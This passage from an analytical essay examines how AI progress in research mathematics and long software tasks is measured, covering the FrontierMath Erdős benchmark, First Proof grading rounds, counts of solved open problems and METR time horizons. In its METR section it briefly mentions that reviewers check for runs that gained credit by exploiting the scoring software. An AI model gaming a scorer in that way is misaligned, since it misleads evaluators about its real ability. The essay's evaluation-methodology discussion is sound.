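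The release's best-known result, about the Riemann zeta function, doesn't fit this average. The function's zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI said that the result didn't come from the standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours. Readers who apply the average to this result will therefore underestimate the work behind it and overestimate what the standard procedure usually produces.

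OpenAI said a single agent had produced almost all the results from a single prompt, which would leave little room for a mathematician to steer the work. But it published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, so outsiders can't check this claim for the rest. Someone also chose the 4,000 problems, and stating a problem precisely can be a real contribution.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

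*FrontierMath Erdős* was an attempt to meet all five objections. Bloom's site listed 1,217 problems in August 2026, of which 652 were open. He had criticized using them to measure AI's progress, because many were obscure and could be solved with small changes to well-known techniques. For the benchmark, he picked those he considered hardest and most interesting. Each had to be a problem whose solution, if found by a person, would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

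The test consists of 68 conjectures written in Lean. A model must prove or disprove each one alone, without internet access. It gets one attempt, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and can consult an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. The checking software accepts a proof only if its statement is identical to the trusted statement, so a model can't succeed by proving something easier.

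A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resolved none, nor did Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. These models can solve difficult problems with known answers. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's earlier benchmark.

Two solutions don't give a precise rate. By the formula for unbroken runs, a model that fails 68 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to 4.3%. If Astra and one rival were equally good and had solved two problems between them, both solutions would have gone to Astra about a quarter of the time. The better evidence for Astra's lead comes from extra attempts that Epoch AI made with larger budgets and varied settings:

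| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, so its success on them in the official run wasn't luck. It solved three others some of the time and failed in all 172 completed attempts at another 56 conjectures. Readers can easily mistake a 3% score for a 3% chance of solving any one of these problems.

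The score depends on the budget. Problem 1, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, dates from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, where n is the size of the set. Astra showed during the official run that the answer is no, at a cost of $405. Epoch AI had metered the model at GPT-5.6 Sol's lower prices and later excluded the solution as over budget. The same run would have scored 4.4% with a $500 limit and zero with a $200 limit.

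At $300 per attempt, each official solution cost about $10,000. Including the extra attempts, Epoch AI spent more than $220,000 on five solutions, or about $44,000 each. Adamczewski and Bloom are right that more spending finds more solutions, but $44,000 is a better guide to the cost for someone who plans to keep trying after the easy problems are solved.

The benchmark's scores are harder to interpret because a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that the argument took 18 pages, while a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof needed. The disproof would probably have scored zero under a $300 limit. Formalization has progressed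 rapidly since then, which should reduce this handicap for newer models.

The conjectures also overlap somewhat. Seven are about sets in which all sums of pairs differ, and one new idea might conceivably solve them all and add 10 points to a score. Three others are incompatible answers to one question about coloring the plane, so a model that proved one could easily disprove the other two.

### How a 3% score and hundreds of solutions fit together

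A model with a low success rate can still solve many problems if it tries enough of them. At a 3% success rate, a company that gave its model 4,000 problems would get 120 solutions. Announcements also combine the successes of every company, mathematician and amateur who tries, while a benchmark score comes from one model with one attempt at each problem.

The two figures also come from different tests. OpenAI used a stronger, unreleased model in October, didn't require Lean proofs, and counted partial results. Its list was broader than Bloom's, which was the hardest tenth of the open Erdős problems. Bloom estimated that before August, AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems that difficult.

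According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, 17 of the 68 problems, a quarter of the list, had been solved by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's release. As recently as September 1, Epoch AI had written that AI breakthroughs on such problems were "real but still fairly uncommon".

This 25% counts solutions by anyone, human or machine, after any number of attempts at any cost, so it can't be compared with Astra's 3%. But Bloom had fixed the list before the solutions appeared, so no developer could have chosen the problems to suit its results. Readers would have been badly wrong to take the 3% as a lasting limit on AI, or to assume that Astra could do what OpenAI's internal model did.

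The solutions will also make the benchmark less useful, because future models may learn them in training. Epoch AI plans to remove problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest. No model it had evaluated by the end of October was recent enough for this to matter.

### Versions of unequal difficulty

The claim "AI solved this problem" can be ambiguous, because many open problems have several versions. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project by Tsoukalas and colleagues that ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. The nine statements came from seven problems, and only four of those were clearly solved. In a fifth, part of the answer depended on which definition of "density" Erdős meant, and one reading remains open. The agent settled two of the three parts of a sixth, and only a variant of the seventh. The project's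 successes could defensibly be counted as nine, seven, five or four.

The October result on the zeta function is also a partial result, in this case toward the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the function's nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Mathematicians had previously shown only that the real parts lie between 0 and 1, excluding a thin sliver at each edge of that strip. OpenAI's model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8 and, by symmetry, that none has one below 1/8, which removed a quarter of the strip. The Lean statement is only nine lines long, so a mismatch with the intended theorem is unlikely. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself.

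The Navier–Stokes problem shows how a small difference in wording can change the difficulty. The equations describe how a fluid such as water flows:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f.

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f an outside force such as stirring. The Millennium Prize question is whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup.

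Under the prize rules, a blowup counts either with no outside force (f = 0) or with a smooth force that the mathematician chooses, provided it fades away at large distances and times. The second setting gives much more freedom, because one can start with a flow that blows up and calculate the force that would produce it. However, it is very hard to keep that force smooth at the moment of the blowup. Since zero is a smooth force, a blowup without any force also proves the forced version, but a blowup that relies on a force doesn't prove the unforced one.

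On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof of the forced version. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. On November 20, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released a proof without a force, according to Tao's blog post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). Both theorems answer the prize question as its rules define it. The November theorem is stronger and closer to what many people imagine the question to be about, a fluid with no outside force acting on it.

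The November proof of the harder version was heavily AI-assisted, with two experts involved, so it would be a mistake to conclude that AI had become able to solve that version alone within ten weeks. Both the problem's difficulty and the human contribution had changed, and comparing the two results can't separate the effects of those changes.

*Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) points to the human research that preceded the September proof and asks what counts as an AI discovery. Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted its method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool couldn't have influenced the model (Live Science, *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, 2026). If Buckmaster is right, the agents still carried out an enormous argument, but they had help choosing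 an approach. A literature search can't settle this kind of dispute because the earlier work was unpublished.

### Counting on a list that companies didn't choose

One remedy for developers choosing their own problems is to count how many problems have been solved on a list compiled by someone else. In December 2026, djbinder did this with open problems ranked by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

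This is strong evidence that something unusual happened. A company can choose which of its results to promote, but not which problems mathematicians have been writing about for decades. The comparison with earlier years uses the same list, so a lenient definition of "resolved" could explain an eightfold increase over the best previous year, in half the time, only if it inflated the 2026 count much more than the earlier ones.

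*No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026), published in August, expresses a common belief that AI's successes are either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. A counterexample can be easier for a machine, because finding one strange object is enough. But AI's results don't depend unusually heavily on counterexamples. In the count of the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the previous decade. OpenAI's October release had almost the same share as AI's results in that count, at 78 of 372, or 21%. Schneier's other category is harder to test, because a simple count can't measure how original a proof is.

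The number of papers that mention a conjecture measures attention, which is only loosely related to difficulty. Papers may mention a conjecture often because other theorems depend on it, or because it is easy to explain. Famous problems may be harder than average, since generations of experts have failed to solve them, but they also attract the most computing power and the best prompts. A mathematician with an obscure problem can't assume that AI has a 32% chance of solving it.

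The date of the ranking matters too. A solved problem attracts many new papers, so a list based on mentions will favor problems that AI has just solved unless it uses only papers from before the solutions. Conversely, if a ranking adds up mentions over several decades, a problem solved in 1995 had little time to accumulate them and may be missing from the top 100, which would make the earlier years look less productive. These effects probably couldn't account for the whole increase, but they could change its size.

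The 100 problems are a total for the whole field, not for any one system. AI solved some alone, and people solved others with heavy AI assistance. The total doesn't include failed attempts or what they cost. Tao said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Most of the failures were still unreported in December, although the successes were no longer scattered.

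The count also doesn't justify predicting another 32 solutions in the next six months. The problems solved first were probably the ones that suited the systems of 2026, so the remaining problems should be harder for those systems on average. How quickly they are solved will depend on how much the models improve.

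## First Proof: research mathematics tested by outsiders

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI on research problems that people have recently solved but not yet published. Unlike the open conjectures that Adamczewski and Bloom used, each problem has a known solution, but a model shouldn't be able to find it online. The project held three rounds in 2026. In February, anyone could try the problems and announce a result. In June and October, the organizers ran the tests themselves and had experts grade the answers.

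### February: open to anyone

On February 5, eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own research, with encrypted answers that they planned to release about a week later. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), each question had a proof of roughly five pages or less. Most were lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger one. The organizers set no formal grading scheme and asked readers not to treat the list as a benchmark.

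The organizers had just tried the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, using two prompts, one of which discouraged web searches. They chose not to coach the models or rerun the queries. The models produced essentially correct answers only to questions 9 and 10. Even this score involves some selection, because the organizers judged the best answer to each question across the models and prompts. Some of the other answers to question 9 were wrong.

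Keeping the solutions off the internet also proved difficult. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that a nearly identical proof for question 9 already existed. The answer to question 10 used a faster method than the question's author had, but she then found its main idea in an existing paper. A rough sketch of the proof for question 1 had once been on that question's author's website, and ChatGPT quoted it as if it were a full proof, without filling in the gaps.

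OpenAI posted ten proofs on February 14. Its chief scientist said that six had a high chance of being correct, but the company lost confidence in its proof of problem 2 after reading the organizers' commentary and other analysis. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists at least five proofs as probably correct, those for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10.

OpenAI used an internal model that was still in training, and tried newer versions as training went on. An early version solved problems 9 and 10, the same two that the public models had solved. OpenAI's researchers sometimes suggested that the model go back to a strategy that had looked promising, and asked it to clarify some proofs after experts commented on them. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts.

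Picking the best attempt could by itself produce a gap between two and five solved problems. By the best-of-n formula, a model with a 20% chance of solving each problem would solve about two of the ten with one attempt at each. With three independent attempts at each and a judge who always recognizes a correct proof, it would solve about five.

This is only a possibility, because real problems differ in difficulty and OpenAI's later versions may have been better. But we can't tell from the two scores how much stronger the internal model was. OpenAI acknowledged that its process was "not as clean as we would like". If the five proofs are correct, they still support the claim that the model could prove at least a few research-level lemmas with some human help.

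Other entries were even harder to interpret. Howlett reported that several seemed to come from weeklong dialogues between people and models, although the rules forbade human mathematical input. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, AI systems collectively solved at least six of the ten problems, but some of the proposed proofs were nearly impossible to check.

### June: the organizers take over

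*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organizers collected new problems for the second round from mathematicians in a wide range of fields. Each problem had to have an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. Contributors could show their problems to AI models only through a service that kept no copy of the prompts. In February, Google had been able to keep prompts for three days and OpenAI for 30.

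Before the test, contributors also wrote a statement explaining what was new in their proof, how it worked and how hard it had been to find. Richard Schwartz, who contributed problem 2, wrote that an AI system would have to either find its own proof or recognize that one of his published papers was relevant and adapt it. He thought a person without that paper might need years.

Any team could apply with a harness that called models available to the public by May 28. The system had to take in all ten problems at once, make one attempt at each without further contact, and finish within 24 hours. There was no limit on tokens. The team had to let First Proof publish the code, answers and logs.

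The organizers ran each system on a fresh rented server. The software could contact the models and download papers, but its developers couldn't send it instructions during the run. Developers still controlled the preparation. For example, OpenAI supplied the prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

About 30 experts then graded 39 answers, mostly during a two-day meeting at Harvard. They knew the systems only by code names, such as Ocelot and Badger. At least two experts read each answer and chose one of four grades: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The first two counted as a pass. An error was minor if the expert would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without anyone checking the correction. Poor writing or missing citations couldn't lower a correct proof's grade below minor revisions.

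The editors combined the reports into one verdict. They knew which system had written each answer, so this last step wasn't blind, but they published the reports so that readers could check their decisions. First Proof has accepted unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI but doesn't use them to pay the editors. Its grading is more independent than OpenAI's grading of its own 2025 olympiad proofs, where OpenAI chose the graders.

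| System | Team | Main model | Passed | Essentially flawless | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus University | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 2 | $3,186 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 2 | $117 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | $4,799 |
| Momus | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | $1,014 |

At least one system passed on each of seven problems: 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey whose authors include nine members of the UCLA team, points out that this doesn't amount to a 70% score for any one system. On problems 8 and 10, the best answers needed major revisions. No system made substantial progress on problem 4.

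The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil did better on problems 3 and 5. Its solution to problem 5, about an equation with random noise, used a new approach that impressed the referees. But if two equally good systems differ on two problems, one or the other will win both half the time, so the counts alone are weak evidence that ProofCouncil's harness helped. Momus's single pass probably understates its ability, because its developers found signs that a software fault had corrupted at least four calls to the model.

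### Six or seven for the best system

News reports differed on ProofCouncil's score. Castelvecchi (2026), in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, reported six, which matches the published verdicts. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reported "six or seven" and explained that some answers were on the edge of the minor-revisions grade.

ProofCouncil gave no answer to problem 6 because OpenAI's service kept returning errors until the harness ran out of time. The editors found it plausible that ProofCouncil would otherwise have earned the top grade. ProofCouncil had done at least as well as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on every other problem, and ChatGPT's answer to problem 6 was essentially flawless.

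First Proof's own later count appears to be seven, since its October announcement describes ProofCouncil's new score of nine as two more than before. Readers can also confuse this seven with the number of problems the four systems solved between them.

ProofCouncil's score on the test should be six, because it never produced a seventh proof. Seven is a reasonable estimate of what it would have scored with a working connection.

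Borderline grading may have contributed too. Problem 3 was to determine the probabilities for which a certain inequality holds, and ProofCouncil passed even though it settled only some cases. The pass is fair because the human solution was also incomplete.

### What the referees caught

On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro easily derived the result from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, but that paper contains no such theorem. On problem 5, ChatGPT misapplied a published result, an error that Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have struggled to notice. The referees often found that AI answers explained routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest one.

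Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting Schwartz's published proof, as he had said they might. Two didn't cite his paper, and the third cited it only as background for a different part of the argument. One of the three reused his terminology and his labels for points, and followed the paper line by line in places. The answers still passed because the mathematics was correct. These answers are good evidence that the models could adapt a known proof to a new setting, but weaker evidence that the models could have discovered its main idea.

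### October: nine out of ten

The third round tested five systems on ten new problems. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models behind each system. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the systems' scores and identifies which ones could search the web.

| System | Main model | Web search | Correct |
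|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | Yes | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | No | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. First Proof's announcement of the results (2026) put the cost at $1,888 for ProofCouncil and $36 for GPT-6 Astra. Using the harness therefore brought two more correct answers for about $1,850 extra. That could be a bargain for a mathematician who has been stuck for months, but it is a poor default for someone with a long list of lemmas. A harness doesn't always help. MerLean, which used Astra as one of its models, solved three fewer problems than Astra did by itself.

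The referees now scored citations and writing separately. They judged the citations adequate in only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 answers and 7 of ProofCouncil's. In June, they had flagged citation problems in 6 of ProofCouncil's 9 answers. The grading method had changed since June, but First Proof also concluded that the leading models had become substantially better at citing earlier work. Writing remained weak, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received a negative average score for it.

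Kimi K3, the model behind Humanize, is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it. Every answer it submitted had major errors. The total cost was about $2,000. The reviewers generally found it less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was ten months old. First Proof concluded that open-weight models lagged in research mathematics by much more than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured on general benchmarks.

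That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one model in one harness. By the formula for unbroken runs, a system that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26%. The harness may also have limited the model's performance, as MerLean's may have done with Astra. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to learn how they fail.

### Comparing June with October

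From June to October, ProofCouncil's score rose from six to nine, and that of OpenAI's model without an outside harness rose from five to seven. Both entries used newer models in October, and the ProofCouncil team had also changed. The problems were new, and their human proofs could run to 12 pages, up from 8 in June. Longer proofs probably made the problems harder, in which case the scores understate the improvement. But length is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a long proof can consist of routine steps.

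Ten problems is also a small sample. If OpenAI's model had a 60% chance of solving each problem in both rounds, it would solve at least two more in the second round than in the first about a quarter of the time. Other evidence makes it very likely that the models improved between June and October, but these two scores can't show by how much.

The October scoring also changed what a system should do when it is unsure. Scores for correctness ran from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. A wrong proof could get a negative score, while a blank or an openly partial answer got zero. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. If p is the chance that a proof is correct, submitting it gains

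p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

points on average, so a system should submit only if p is above one half.

Anthropic's Siege declined to answer five of the ten problems, so its 3 out of 10 is also 3 out of the 5 it submitted. If it had a 30% chance of solving each problem it declined, submitting all five would on average have added 1.5 correct answers but lowered its total score by 2 points. Mathematicians who have to check the proofs may prefer a system that declines problems it is unlikely to solve, but counting only correct answers gives no credit for declining. For these reasons, *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the two rounds into a single success rate.

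Testing newer systems on the June problems would be a cleaner measure of progress. Jiang and colleagues, who include many of the people behind UCLA's June entry, tried this with a new harness called Ansatz. They counted all ten problems as passes, including a partial answer to problem 3, compared with five for the June entry.

The October results are much weaker evidence than the June results. The team counted nine solutions, but it lifted the time limit for two problems and had a language model compare the results with the published answers instead of checking the proofs. Jiang and colleagues warn that these results differ from expert validation. AI reviewers can also disagree. In one experiment, Ansatz reviewed its own work as it went along, and a fresh AI reviewer later rejected 20 of the 206 claims Ansatz had accepted.

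### How screening lowers a score

The organizers' choices affected the scores too. Before the June test, contributors tried their problems on versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes. The organizers dropped two problems because the models had found results in the literature that solved them or nearly did. None of the models solved any of the ten that remained.

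This screening is reasonable if the aim is to find problems that need new ideas. But it removes problems that AI can already solve, so the final score will be lower than on a typical set of the same kind. Suppose the screening models can solve a share s of typical problems, and a stronger system can solve all of those plus a fraction q of the rest. Its success rate on typical problems is

s + (1 − s) × q,

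but a test that uses only the rest will give a score of q. If s is 40% and q is 50%, the system can solve 70% of typical problems but will score 50% on the test.

The two dropped problems give a rough idea of the effect in June. If ProofCouncil had kept them and solved both, its score would have been 8 out of 12, or 67%, instead of 60%. The full effect may be larger, because the organizers had asked for problems that needed a "nonstandard insight", so contributors had probably left out many routine problems before any model saw them.

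A model that fails to solve a problem in screening might still solve it on a second try, or with 24 hours instead of 30 minutes. This weakens the effect of screening but doesn't remove it.

Screening can also distort comparisons between systems. Momus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the screening models, so its own model had already failed every problem in the test. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not used for screening because it wasn't available through a service that kept no data. It had a smaller disadvantage, since the closely related GPT-5.5 was used. This difference may explain part of the gap between ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's score of five and Momus's score of one.

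The February organizers wrote that their questions came from "the true distribution" of questions mathematicians were working on. This claim is too strong. They tested about 20 questions to find the boundary of what models could solve and then chose ten, which pushes scores down. They also favored short proofs, which raises scores, since many research problems need far more than five or eight pages. First Proof also did not test whether models could find good questions or invent the concepts needed to answer them, both of which are part of a mathematician's work.

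### Systems and people left out

The June rules allowed only public models. This excluded Google's Aletheia, a system designed for mathematics, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, as well as OpenAI's internal models, one of which had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May. The June scores therefore show what a mathematician with enough money could get from AI at the time, and almost certainly understate what the companies could do privately.

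In Howlett's June article, Lauren Williams, one of the organizers, defended the rule as a public service. Mathematicians can't use a private model, and outsiders can't rerun it to check a result. Kevin Barreto, a mathematician at Cambridge, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked to see internal models tested to learn where the frontier was. Both aims are sensible but hard to serve with one set of rules.

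The test did not establish the headline of Castelvecchi's article, "Humans outperform AI". People had solved all ten problems because the organizers accepted only solved ones. The contributors were specialists working on questions they had chosen. The two mathematicians behind problem 6 reported four to five months of serious effort, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it for $11. Problem 4, which no system solved, took Larry Guth about a third of his working time for two weeks. A real human baseline would require mathematicians to attempt one another's problems under the same 24-hour limit.

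## Putting results of different difficulty on one scale

First Proof's October problems were probably harder than its June ones, but nobody could tell by how much, so the scores couldn't be used to measure how fast the systems had improved. Difficulty normalization means adjusting results for how hard the tasks or conditions were, so they can be compared. Evan Chen's ratings of olympiad problems and the reweighted crash rates for driverless cars are simple examples. More general methods measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, how well other AI models do on it, or the knowledge and skills it requires.

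These methods use ideas from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had answered different questions. Its basic formula gives the chance that someone of ability C answers a question of difficulty D:

P = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

When a model's ability equals a question's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The slope α determines how sharply that chance changes as ability and difficulty move apart. The Bradley–Terry formula behind Chatbot Arena has the same form, with another model's ability in place of the question's difficulty.

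### Difficulty as human working time

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

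To calculate a horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. If t is the time a task takes a person, h the model's horizon and p its chance of success, then

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t),

where β is the slope for each doubling of task length. With a four-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the formula gives an 88% chance of success on one-hour tasks and 12% on sixteen-hour tasks. The 80% horizon would be about an hour and a half.

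The formula can put results from different tasks on one scale. Suppose one model completes 73% of one-hour tasks and another completes 27% of four-hour tasks. With a slope of 1, both have a horizon of two hours.

METR's suite had 228 tasks for most of 2026, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people METR times have about five years of relevant experience on average but don't know the particular project, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A two-hour task therefore takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less.

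For each AI model, METR picks a harness and adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks, then runs the model six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers check for runs that got credit by exploiting the scoring software.

A model with a two-hour horizon can have a chance of success far from 50% on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, never completed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user can therefore estimate the chance of success on a two-hour task better from one or two trial runs than from the task's length.

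The formula is also less certain at high reliability. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler pattern, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. With a four-hour horizon, that gives a success rate of 84% on one-hour tasks, close to the 88% from METR's curve. But the longest tasks the model could complete 99% of the time would take a human about 3.5 minutes, compared with 10 minutes from METR's curve. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

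### From minutes to a working week

These are some of METR's estimates:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | About a working week | Not given |

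The first four rows come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the Opus 4.6 figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The last row comes from a new version of the test that METR released in November. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

The intervals widened because METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. If a model completes nearly everything in a suite, its results can't show where its success rate would fall to 50%. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

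Adding longer tasks takes a lot of work. The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work, and the models might improve a good deal before the timing was finished.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the earlier ones, as well as more open-ended work. The "working week" in the table therefore comes from a different set of tasks than the other entries.

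Changing the tasks can change the estimates a lot. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. A new harness explains some of this, but METR attributes most of it to the tasks and to noise. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Both suites came from the same organization and shared most of their tasks, so a developer choosing its own tasks could probably cause larger shifts.

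### How far to trust the human times

METR sets a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of people who completed it. This excludes people who failed, so a task that three people fail and a fourth finishes in two hours counts as a two-hour task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in these task lengths as large as the typical difference between people could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

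The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because overestimating every human time by a factor of two would double every horizon without changing the growth rate. But an error that grows with task length would change it. This could happen if METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

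The scale also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), and fitted its shape to the data. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere.

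In that flat region, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves also predicted results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's formula did.

This correction matters mostly for models of GPT-4's era. For the strongest models in the data, the old and new curves nearly coincide. But the longest tasks took about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the straight line continues beyond them. If the curve flattens again, a model could go from a one-week to a one-month horizon with little improvement, and if it steepens, a large improvement could lengthen the horizon only slightly.

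*BRIDGE* (2026) predicts how long a task takes people from how well AI models do on it, to avoid the expense of timing people. This could extend the scale to many existing benchmarks, but it makes human time a weaker check. If a task is slow for people but easy for AI, the predicted time will tend to be too short.

### Other fields and less tidy work

METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons outside software, but the lengths of those horizons differed greatly. It expects horizons for all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so "a two-hour horizon" means little unless the field of work is specified.

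In some fields, human time is a poor measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian point to an earlier METR study in which human time was only weakly related to AI success at understanding videos. Models fail some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds, yet can quickly finish other work that would take a person weeks. A time horizon calculated for such a field wouldn't reliably predict which tasks the model could do.

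METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and a result that software can score. In its original study, METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, it found that their success drops substantially when people, rather than software, judge the whole result.

The November update tested this kind of work directly. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. These results are a good reason not to apply GPT-6 Astra's working-week horizon to jobs that require judgment, though two tasks don't establish a general limit on AI judgment.

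In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares predicted time horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the predictions for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. His figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

These gaps are large enough to matter, and Faisal reports that OpenAI acknowledges a similar difference in its own data between work that can be checked and work that relies heavily on judgment. But Naam's predictions come from converting a general index of AI ability into time horizons, so they are not METR measurements of those models.

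An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, such as those missing a necessary file. If 15% of tasks are impossible, the model must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 1, this makes the horizon 2.6 times shorter. If 19% are impossible, it is eight times shorter, and above 20% the model can't reach 80% at any length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. They could explain part of the gap, but nobody can tell how much without knowing how many there were.

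### Estimating ability and difficulty together

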